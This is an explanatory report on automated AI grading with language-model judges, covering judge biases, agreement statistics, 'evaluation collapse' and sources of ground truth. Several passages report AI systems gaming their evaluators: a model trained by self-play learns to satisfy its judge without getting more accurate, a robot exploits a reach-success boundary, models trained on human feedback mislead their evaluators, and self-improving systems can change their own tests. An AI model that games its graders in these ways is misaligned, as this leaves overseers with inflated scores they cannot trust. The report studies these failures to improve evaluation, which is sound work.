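# Grounding automated AI evaluation in human judgment and real-world outcomes

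## Automated graders and the human labels behind them

Automated evaluation uses software to grade what AI systems produce, such as answers, summaries, advice or whole conversations. When a task has one short correct answer, the software can compare the output with that answer as text. Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers and companies increasingly use a second language model to grade the output. This model is called a *judge*, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Judges now rank competing models, filter content, determine whether a draft needs another revision and supply the reward signal used to train new models.

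A judge's verdict is useful only if it tracks something people care about, such as whether the answer is correct or whether its intended users would find it adequate. This is the *ground truth*. Verdicts can stop tracking it, and the usual check is to have people label some of the same outputs.

### One answer and three ways to grade it

Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in 2026, describes a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One human reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate. Another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline. Both have read the answer properly, but they disagree about what the chatbot is for, and neither label means much until someone with the authority to settle that question does so. If the agency rules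 that an answer must enable a citizen to apply in time, the correct label is a fail.

An exact-match check compares the answer with a stored reference. This works well for arithmetic or multiple choice and takes almost no computation. It also fails this answer, but it would fail a complete one too, because nobody words three paragraphs of advice exactly as the reference does. A looser check that searched the text for the date would catch this omission, but would also pass an answer that attached the right date to the wrong scheme.

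A judge reads the whole answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge's input as the item to grade, the criteria, the type of comparison and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a result and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

That result usually takes one of three forms. A judge that grades pass or fail returns "fail" for the scheme answer, provided its criteria cover omissions. A judge that scores might return 3 out of 5, and someone then has to choose a cut-off. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge that states a preference picks the better of two answers. Because preferences need no fixed standard, they don't show whether either answer is good enough. The scheme answer would beat a rival with the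 wrong eligibility rules, even though both are unfit for use. A ranking combines the preferences between every pair of answers, so a ranking of eight answers contains 28 preferences.

Human labels come in the same forms. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences in which people graded long pieces of generated text. About 26% of the papers used two-way judgments such as pass or fail, 22% used pairwise comparisons, and most of the rest used some kind of scale. The papers most often used three graders, and the median sample was 170 items. When several people label one item, researchers often combine their labels into a single *gold label*, by majority vote or averaging, and treat it as correct. Only 46% of the papers reported how much the graders agreed before their labels were combined.

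### Why judges spread

Human annotation is expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two judges score 2,000 answers on five dimensions each for $77.81. They estimated that human annotation would cost $5,000 to $7,500, at least 64 times as much. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report that judges in late 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 pairwise verdicts. They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, at a cost of 2 to 20 cents per 1,000 verdicts.

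Automated judges are also faster than people. The general-purpose judges in that comparison took roughly three to six seconds per verdict, and many can run at once. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers averaged 54 seconds to label a short conversation excerpt unaided. The tasks differ, so only the order of magnitude is comparable. Speed matters most in large studies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,760 judgments on medical answers and consultations, most of them rankings of eight long texts at a time, and no clinic could spare enough doctors to make that many.

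Generating long free-form text has also become a main focus of AI research, and older automated metrics evaluate such text poorly. In an automated count, Mei and colleagues found 289 papers on long-form generation at the 2023 meeting of ACL, a leading conference in the field, and about two thirds of them included human evaluation. In 2025 there were 806 such papers, and the share had fallen to 44%. Half of the papers that the team read by hand used AI judges.

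### What sways a judge

Judges respond to features of an answer that don't affect its quality. The best-known example is *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers test for it by swapping the two answers and asking again. Lukassen and colleagues found that, beyond the changes produced by repetition alone, swapping changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, but no more than 6 for any of five judges from 2026. Difficulty still affects how often judges reverse their verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report that the median judge among 16 reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human labels, and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items are harder and have objectively correct answers.

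*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer regardless of its content. Its direction now depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its judges preferred longer answers, but one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred concise ones. All five 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues turned against padding, even when it was added to the better answer. The two answers in that study differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces, so some of those reversals may have been fair.

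*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first when that answer is in fact the best. To account for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the same answer received from the seven other judges. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average. They cannot all have been right, because the correct ranks of the eight answers would average 4.5, and the gap implies that the judges' rankings of their own answers averaged about 3.4.

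The preference extends to models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open-weight models and found that answers gained 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support when the judge came from the same family. Familiarity may explain part of this, since same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judges per word fragment.

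The longer catalogue that Lukassen and colleagues worked from also includes:

- emotional tone
- invented citations
- a claim that most people prefer one answer
- a famous model's name attached to an answer
- irrelevant remarks about an answer's author
- the author's stated social identity
- a tendency to overlook broken reasoning when the final result is right

By the study's threshold of 5 wrong reactions in 100, famous names and claims of majority support no longer biased any of the 2026 general-purpose judges, but tone and citations still affected their judgments.

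### A hundred graded answers

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers pass or fail, and assume for now that we know which 60 are good and which 40 are bad.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly bad | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which judge and truth coincide: 54 + 28 = 82 out of 100, or 82%.

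Some of that agreement would arise by luck. If the judge had dealt out its 66 passes and 34 fails blindly, it would still have matched the truth on an expected share of 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.532 of the items. *Cohen's kappa* expresses how much of the remaining room the judge actually covers. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62.

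A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A judge that passed everything would agree with the truth on 60 of these answers but have a kappa of 0. The two measures can differ widely in practice. Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, excluding ties, had a kappa of about 0.48.

Readers cannot tell from either number whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, here 54 / 60 = 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it fails, here 28 / 40 = 0.70. This judge is too lenient, giving a pass rate of 66% for a system whose true rate is 60%. A harsh judge that failed every bad answer and 18 of the good ones would have the same 82% agreement but give a pass rate of 42%.

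*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It suits judges that give scores, and a common variant, Spearman's, compares only the order of the scores. With a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the correlation in the table is also about 0.62, but correlation and kappa won't always match on other data. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors, so a judge that gave every answer one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the true scores.

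### Consistent and wrong

In a real evaluation, nobody has the "truly good" row from the invented table, so human labels stand in for it. But people can agree with one another and still be wrong. Tallam gives the example of five reviewers who share one misunderstanding. Suppose all five think their task is to check the eligibility rules. They would pass the scheme answer unanimously, and pass it again next week, even though the citizen would still miss the deadline.

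Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is the consistency of scores across repetitions or graders, and *validity* is the degree to which scores measure what they are intended to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues associate random error with lower reliability and systematic error with lower validity. Averaging over more reviewers reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake they all make, so the agency could hire fifty reviewers with the same misreading and get the same wrong label.

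An automated judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased by the position of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest repeatability of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, at 0.992. It also chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both.

An automated judge can do well on a consistency test because it fails to respond to changes that should alter its verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges scientific claims with two kinds of edit. Some edits changed the wording but kept the meaning, while others were small changes that made a claim broader or more confident than its evidence allowed. Human annotators decided which edits overstated the claim. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless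 edits, they changed it for only 32% of the overstatements.

### Two meanings of "anchor"

The word *anchor* has two unrelated meanings in this literature. It can mean a source of labels, independent of both the judge and the system under test, that is used to check or correct the judge. Awuni and colleagues use it in this sense. They worried that answers from the judge's own model family might simply be better, so they used the consensus of two human annotators as a "human quality anchor", and the family preference did not shrink.

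*Anchoring bias* is the pull of a value seen first on a later judgment. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judges for a similar effect by adding a random low score to the prompt and presenting it as the result of an earlier round of grading. Seven gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and the share of answers it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. The inserted note also described the answer as a revision, however, so the low score may not explain the whole drop.

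*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses "anchor" in two senses in a single passage. It warns of "anchoring effects" and then recommends a scored example that "anchors the judge's scoring scale". In this report, *anchor* alone means the independent source of labels, and the bias is called an *anchoring effect*.

Anchoring bias can make human labels unsuitable for testing a model, because labels influenced by the model's suggestions are not independent of it. Schroeder and colleagues had 410 people label conversation excerpts and showed some of these people a language model's suggestions. The suggestions saved no time, but people adopted many of them, and the model then scored better against the labels it had influenced.

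The agency with the chatbot therefore has three things to decide besides which judge to buy. The first is what to check the judge against: a verifiable fact, such as whether citizens' applications arrived in time, or a set of human labels, and how many. The second is whose judgment to use, since an official can tell whether an answer quotes the rule correctly and a citizen can tell whether the instructions are possible to follow. The third is who does which part of the work, because the same hour of a reviewer's time can go into writing the criteria, labelling a random sample or settling the cases that the judge grades with low confidence.

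## Evaluation collapse: when a judge's scores stop tracking the truth

In the table of a hundred answers, the judge passed 66 when only 60 were good. The agency might accept an error of that size, but the table describes one version of the chatbot, and the developers will keep changing it. Suppose they try many revisions and keep those that raise the pass rate. Some months later, the judge still passes 54 of every 60 good answers, but it now passes 36 of every 40 bad ones. The pass rate has risen from 66% to 90%, while the share of good answers is still 60%.

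*Evaluation collapse* occurs when automated scores keep rising, or keep agreeing with one another, but no longer track ground truth. The term has no settled definition. tianpan.co's *The Eval That Converges, Then Quietly Collapses* (2026) applies "collapse" to human graders. In its example, a team trains each new group of raters to reproduce the existing gold labels, so agreement rises while the labels preserve one group's interpretation of the criteria. People who train models more often use the term *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

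Evaluation collapse is easy to confuse with three other problems. In *model collapse*, models lose quality and diversity because developers train them on text that other models wrote. In evaluation collapse, the measurement fails, while the system itself may stay the same or improve. *Benchmark saturation* means that systems get nearly everything right, so a test can no longer separate them, but their high scores are accurate. *Test-data contamination* means that test items have leaked into a system's training data. A judge can grade every answer correctly, but the score still doesn't predict performance on new items. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for contamination by collecting human labels on fresh topics and checking whether performance drops. Fresh topics alone would not expose a collapsed judge, because the judge would make the same mistakes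 on them.

### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting evaluation collapse has four premises:

1. A judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks.
2. Developers select or train systems on the judge's verdicts.
3. Selection and training therefore favour the errors that the judge misses.
4. Nothing inside the loop reveals this.

If all four hold, scores will rise whether or not the system improves.

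A judge has some knowledge of its own and usually accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so it does not score plausibility alone. But there is plenty of evidence that an answer's appearance affects its verdict a good deal. Chehbouni and colleagues report that judges often conflate separate criteria, so a fluent answer also gets a higher score for relevance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges that rewarded tidy names and helpful comments in code but gave too little weight to defects that matter only when the program runs. In one case, the judge gave a codebase 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave it 2. In search, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) cites a finding by Alaofi and colleagues that many of the passages models wrongly marked as relevant contained words from the query.

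Errors of this kind would do limited damage if they affected only the judge's scores. The argument depends on their effects once a system starts to learn from those scores.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) tested this with small Qwen3 models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions per round, then judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted one. This is a form of *self-play*, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

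Ground truth came from an exact-match check of the final answer on 1,319 separate test problems. The check was independent, since no judge saw it and no training used it. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The model had learned to satisfy its judge but had not improved at mathematics. With five rounds of training, the pass rate on a smaller test set was also near 0.9, and accuracy was again flat.

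The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the judge accepted 91% of them after self-play, up from 65% before. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic, so crude tricks do not explain the rise.

To test whether the training method itself caused the inflation, Zhou kept the data and algorithm the same but used exact match instead of the judge to decide which answers to prefer. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. In the matching experiment, which rewarded the judge's approval, the pass rate had risen by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts.

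Other judges did not catch the errors either. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. Zhou also combined the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges into a panel that accepted an answer only when all three did. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable run and 65% on average. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 497 wrong answers in the most favourable run, but they accepted 581. Judges that respond to the same surface signals miss the same mistakes, so combining them cannot in general remove the errors they share. Training the model against the panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%.

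Inflation does not always occur, however. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both student and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

A short calculation shows which systems are exposed. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is 1 minus its specificity. The judge's pass rate *p* adds the right answers it accepts to the wrong ones it accepts:

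p = a·s + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap, or *judge bias*, which is the judge's average score for a system minus the system's true average:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − s)

The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but that the judge accepts, and the second is the share that are good but that it rejects. For the agency's original hundred answers, the gap is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which matches the difference between 66% and 60%. For the Qwen model before self-play, it is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51. The judge therefore overstated accuracy by about 51 percentage points before training, and self-play added about 23 more.

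The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that *f* and *s* both equal 1 and the gap equals 1 − *a*. Zhou calls this ceiling a falsifiable bound, but it holds because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, and no experiment could break it unless accuracy changed. The measurements do show how close training brings the gap to the ceiling. The ceiling in the table uses accuracy before self-play.

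| Setting | Accuracy before | Ceiling | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, short answers, 1,319 problems | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, short answers, 128 problems | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

For the first two rows, Zhou kept accuracy artificially low by switching off the models' reasoning mode and making them return a brief structured answer. Once the 4B model could reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap shrank to 9 points. On the factual questions, the judge was slightly too harsh. The 74-point gap therefore shows what can happen when a system is usually wrong, as systems often are on the tasks that developers most want them to learn. It does not estimate the error in an ordinary evaluation of a competent system.

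A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. With reasoning allowed, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers that remained after self-play, but its pass rate looked nearly right because few remained. That judge would be close to useless to an agency concerned about the one citizen in ten who gets bad advice.

Scores also inflated without suppressed reasoning or any training, because picking the judge's favourite from a large pool tends to select programs it overrates. Zhou had a 1.7B Qwen model, reasoning freely, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and pick the one it judged best. The gap between the model's scores and the hidden-test results was 0.20 with one program to choose from and 0.59 with 16, although the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

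### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen judge that accepted so many wrong answers could solve 93% of the same problems on its own. Zhou attributes the difference to an anchoring effect, in which seeing a finished answer in the prompt biases the judge's own solution towards it. Telling the judge to solve the problem independently and to reject when uncertain still left a false acceptance rate of 0.719 on a subset of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the candidate's answer throughout.

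A judge that has committed to its own answer can accept a wrong one only by independently making the same mistake. If it solves 93% of the problems, that can happen at most 7% of the time. The judge that received only the instruction accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it cannot have been working independently.

Hiding the candidate's answer from the judge altogether worked equally well. Across all 1,319 problems, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used this blind check as the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the score inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics again stayed flat.

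The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. In the programming experiment, having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B model but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B model, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. Extra computation may also explain part of the benefit, since the blind solver in the Gemma experiment could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256. The method also requires a final answer that software can match, which the agency's three paragraphs of advice lack. Before reading the advice, a judge might instead commit to a list of what a citizen needs to know, but Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

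These results weaken the claim that the problem can't be detected from inside the loop. When the judge can solve the task, using the same model a second time, independently, exposes errors that its verdicts miss. But the metrics developers normally watch did not reliably reveal the problem. The pass rate rose as it would have for a real improvement. Output length was also unreliable, because the inflated Gemma runs produced longer outputs while the errors that the Qwen judge wrongly accepted got shorter.

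### Circularity in search evaluation

A search system ranks passages by their estimated relevance to a query. A judge of search systems also estimates relevance, then scores each system by how high it ranked the relevant passages. Developers can therefore use a good judge as a component of the search system. If the same judge then scores that system, it is evaluating rankings it helped produce. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, call this *circularity*.

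*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) measured the effects of evaluation collapse on entries to the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, an evaluation campaign run by the US standards agency NIST. Human assessors and Umbrela, a judge built on a language model, had both graded the entries. The paper compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the top 60 systems, tau was 0.84, meaning the two rankings disagreed on about 8% of pairs. Tau was only 0.51 among the top 20, the systems that researchers most need to tell apart.

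They then simulated a future in which every team uses the judge. They reordered each system's results by Umbrela's labels, then scored them again with the same labels. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, and tau fell to 0.63. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with human labels. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, which means the judge and people disagreed on seven of only ten pairs. The simulation is a worst case because it used the same labels for reordering and scoring. The human labels also covered only 27 queries.

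One team had already tried something similar in the competition itself, submitting an entry built to score well with a judge, using GPT-4o and a prompt from an earlier study. The entry came 5th in the automated ranking and 28th in the human one.

The same evidence complicates the argument, because reordering search results with the judge's labels also consistently improved them by human standards. In the competition, adding a model's relevance grades to the standard baseline moved a plain entry from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking. Optimising for a judge promotes both the good answers it scores correctly and the bad answers it overrates, and in search the good answers evidently had the larger effect. Systems can therefore improve even as evaluation collapse sets in, but evaluators can no longer tell how much the systems have improved or which one is best.

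Keeping a judge's criteria secret helps only if developers cannot guess them. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a system to suit a judge that checks answers for a list of expected facts. The system scored nearly perfectly when the judge's prompt or the facts leaked, or when the system could predict them.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether a language-model judge would favour rankings by language models even when nobody had engineered it to. They compared those rankings with a near-perfect one built from human relevance labels. On queries from 2019, the near-perfect ranking scored 0.89 under human labels, and the best model-based ranking scored 0.75. A Gemini judge reversed the order, giving the near-perfect ranking 0.86 and the model-based one 0.95. The near-perfect ranking was bound to win under the labels used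 to build it, so the reversal is the judge's mistake only if the human labels are right. They found no sign that the judge preferred text that a model had rewritten.

Soboroff makes a more basic objection, that an answer key limits the performance an evaluation can measure. Suppose a judge writes the key and labels 90 of 100 passages correctly. A search system that gets all 100 right would score 90, while one that copies the judge would score 100. The scores would not show that the first system was better.

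An answer key written by people also sets a ceiling on measured performance, as Soboroff accepts. He argues that human performance is the proper ideal because search systems exist to extend what people can do. This is less persuasive where models label better than the people available for hire, as a Microsoft team he quotes found in web search. In such cases, a model's labels may set a higher ceiling than a hired labeller's. But a system built on the same model can still reach that ceiling just by agreeing with the labels, and the score would not distinguish this agreement from quality.

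Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a judge's agreement with people, the usual defence for using it, goes out of date. Researchers validate a judge on current systems, developers then build it into new ones, and the earlier agreement no longer applies to the systems the judge is grading. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that the leaderboard still looks sound, which encourages more developers to build the judge into their systems. They can also copy most safeguards on the judge's side, such as varied prompts or several judges, into those systems. Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgments of current systems in every cycle, reasoning that nobody can build human judgment into a system. However, Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the human evaluators.

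### Self-improving systems and automated research

Developers sometimes train and select systems on judges' verdicts. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched the literature up to 17 October 2026 and examined 114 studies of AI systems that use their own outputs, evaluations or experience to improve themselves or other systems. Ninety of the studies describe their own work as recursive self-improvement, meaning that each improvement should help to produce the next. In 34 of the 90, a model judge or the system's own judgment helped guide the changes. In 14, the system could change its own evaluator or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. Most of the 90 studies worked on tasks with checkable results, such as code.

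Systems that automate scientific research depend more heavily on internal checks. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *validation collapse* for replacing independent validation with self-review, review by models of the same family, or benchmark scores. The paper audited 21 systems and classed 15 as strong cases of validation collapse. The other six had added safeguards such as review by a different model or a check of citations, but none had an independent check that could stop the loop. The audit classified the systems' designs and did not test whether any of their findings were false, so it shows that the systems are exposed to evaluation collapse, not that collapse has occurred. This exposure is not inevitable. Outside the 21, Wang and colleagues point to Robin, a drug-discovery system that treats a candidate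 molecule as validated only after laboratory tests, and to a mathematics project in which proof-checking software and a mathematician both worked inside the loop.

The census by Chen and colleagues separates two kinds of independence that a final evaluation needs. *Independence of tasks* means that nobody used the test tasks to choose between versions of the system. Without it, luck alone produces apparent progress. If a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference and scores each with some random error, it will on average accept about four of them and report a gain of 2.5 standard deviations of that error, but the gain will disappear on fresh tasks.

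*Independence of the grader* means that the final grader does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. If the loop has raised the development judge's bias by 20 points and the final grader shares half of that bias, the final evaluation overstates the improvement by 10 points, however many new tasks it includes. Judges from different model families can still share errors, as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges did in the self-play study.

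Of the 90 studies, 81 reported some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development, but only 54, or 60%, used tasks that were not used in selection. That share is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. Where they disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. The share in the corrected sample was 45%, so the AI assistant had given the studies too much credit, which is the kind of error the census was designed to study.

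Studies with an independent grader are harder to count, because the type of grader does not determine whether it shares the judge's errors. In the census, the risk of shared errors is greatest in the 25 studies with open-ended or mixed tasks. For the final evaluation, one of these relied on people alone, four on a model judge alone and 15 on a mixture, while five reported no evaluation beyond the development tasks. Of the 65 studies on checkable tasks, 57 relied on running the output or on reference labels for theirs.

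In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results show gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside evaluation. The true number is unknown, because 64 of the 90 self-described studies did not report scores in a form that would reveal a divergence. Of the 26 that did, 22 found one, although researchers may be more likely to publish both sets of scores when the two differ. The problem also occurs with evaluators that are not language models. In one robotics study, changes kept passing their tests over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful within a spherical boundary, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on its surface. In another system, MASS, a single model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Scores from model judges rose, while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

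## What can serve as ground truth

The hidden exact-match check exposed the inflated scores in Zhou's self-play experiment because no judge saw it, no training used it, and a school math problem has one right answer. Few tasks offer all of that. The agency needs a source of labels that can do the same job for three paragraphs of advice, and a good anchor has to meet four conditions:

- *Independence.* The source does not share the errors of the judge or of the system under test, and neither of them can influence it.
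- *Relevance.* The label records the thing that the evaluation makes a claim about. A label for "quotes the rule correctly" doesn't support the claim that citizens can apply in time.
- *Low error.* Wrong labels are rare compared with the differences that the evaluation has to detect.
- *Availability.* Someone can produce labels for these items at a bearable price, before anyone has to act on them.

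Meeting one condition often makes it harder to meet another. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code while the AI evaluators that score them also improve. To stop the evaluators drifting, they kept a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and a new evaluator could replace the old one only if it did reliably better on that set. They acknowledge that this keeps the evaluation tied to whatever the fixed set can already measure.

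### Exact answers and formal proofs

Software can grade some outputs without judgment by comparing a final answer with a key, running code against tests, or verifying each step of a formal proof. These checks are easy to repeat, and fluent wording doesn't affect the result. But people write the key, the tests and the statement to be proved, and any mistakes they make carry over into the grading.

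A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so the reasoning in a proof it accepts is almost certainly valid. Among recent AI results, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, cite a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle that resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Errors can still enter when someone translates a problem into formal language. For example, someone formalising a theorem about odd primes might mistakenly write "for every even prime greater than 2". No such prime exists, so every claim about them is true, and the checker will accept a proof that they are all perfect squares. Real mistakes are subtler, such as a missing condition, but the checker cannot detect those either. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but no longer the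 whole proof.

Exact-answer checks often err by rejecting correct answers. In one problem from the benchmark PHYBench, the key gives the tension in a rope as √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the rule-based grader gave it zero. Physicists reviewed 130 questions that the model had apparently failed on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics and found that the grader had rejected a correct answer in 88 of them.

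### Tests passed and work accepted

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real issues in open-source projects. A model solves a task if its code change passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the projects' maintainers would accept such changes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their judgments.

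To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. On average, the test scores were 24 percentage points above the adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points above the raw ones.

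Reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to failure to fix the bug. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model had a chance to respond to feedback, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable comes from the tests, and better models do not automatically close it.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's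 500, even though three experts had reviewed each task before release.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two. Other tests covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models score 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

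Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, tried to build the maintainers' standards into the grading of its benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would merge. One task asked for a new function to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could have sent the two parts of the message to different places. A language model still grades style against the maintainers' criteria, so that part of the score needs its own ground truth.

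### Wrong answers in the key

If a share *e* of the labels in an answer key is wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores 1 − *e*. A higher score means the system reproduces some of the key's mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a document classification dataset, so a perfect classifier would score about 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with the key on only 1.2% of documents, so it must match the wrong label on at least 9.3% of documents, or nearly nine in ten of the errors.

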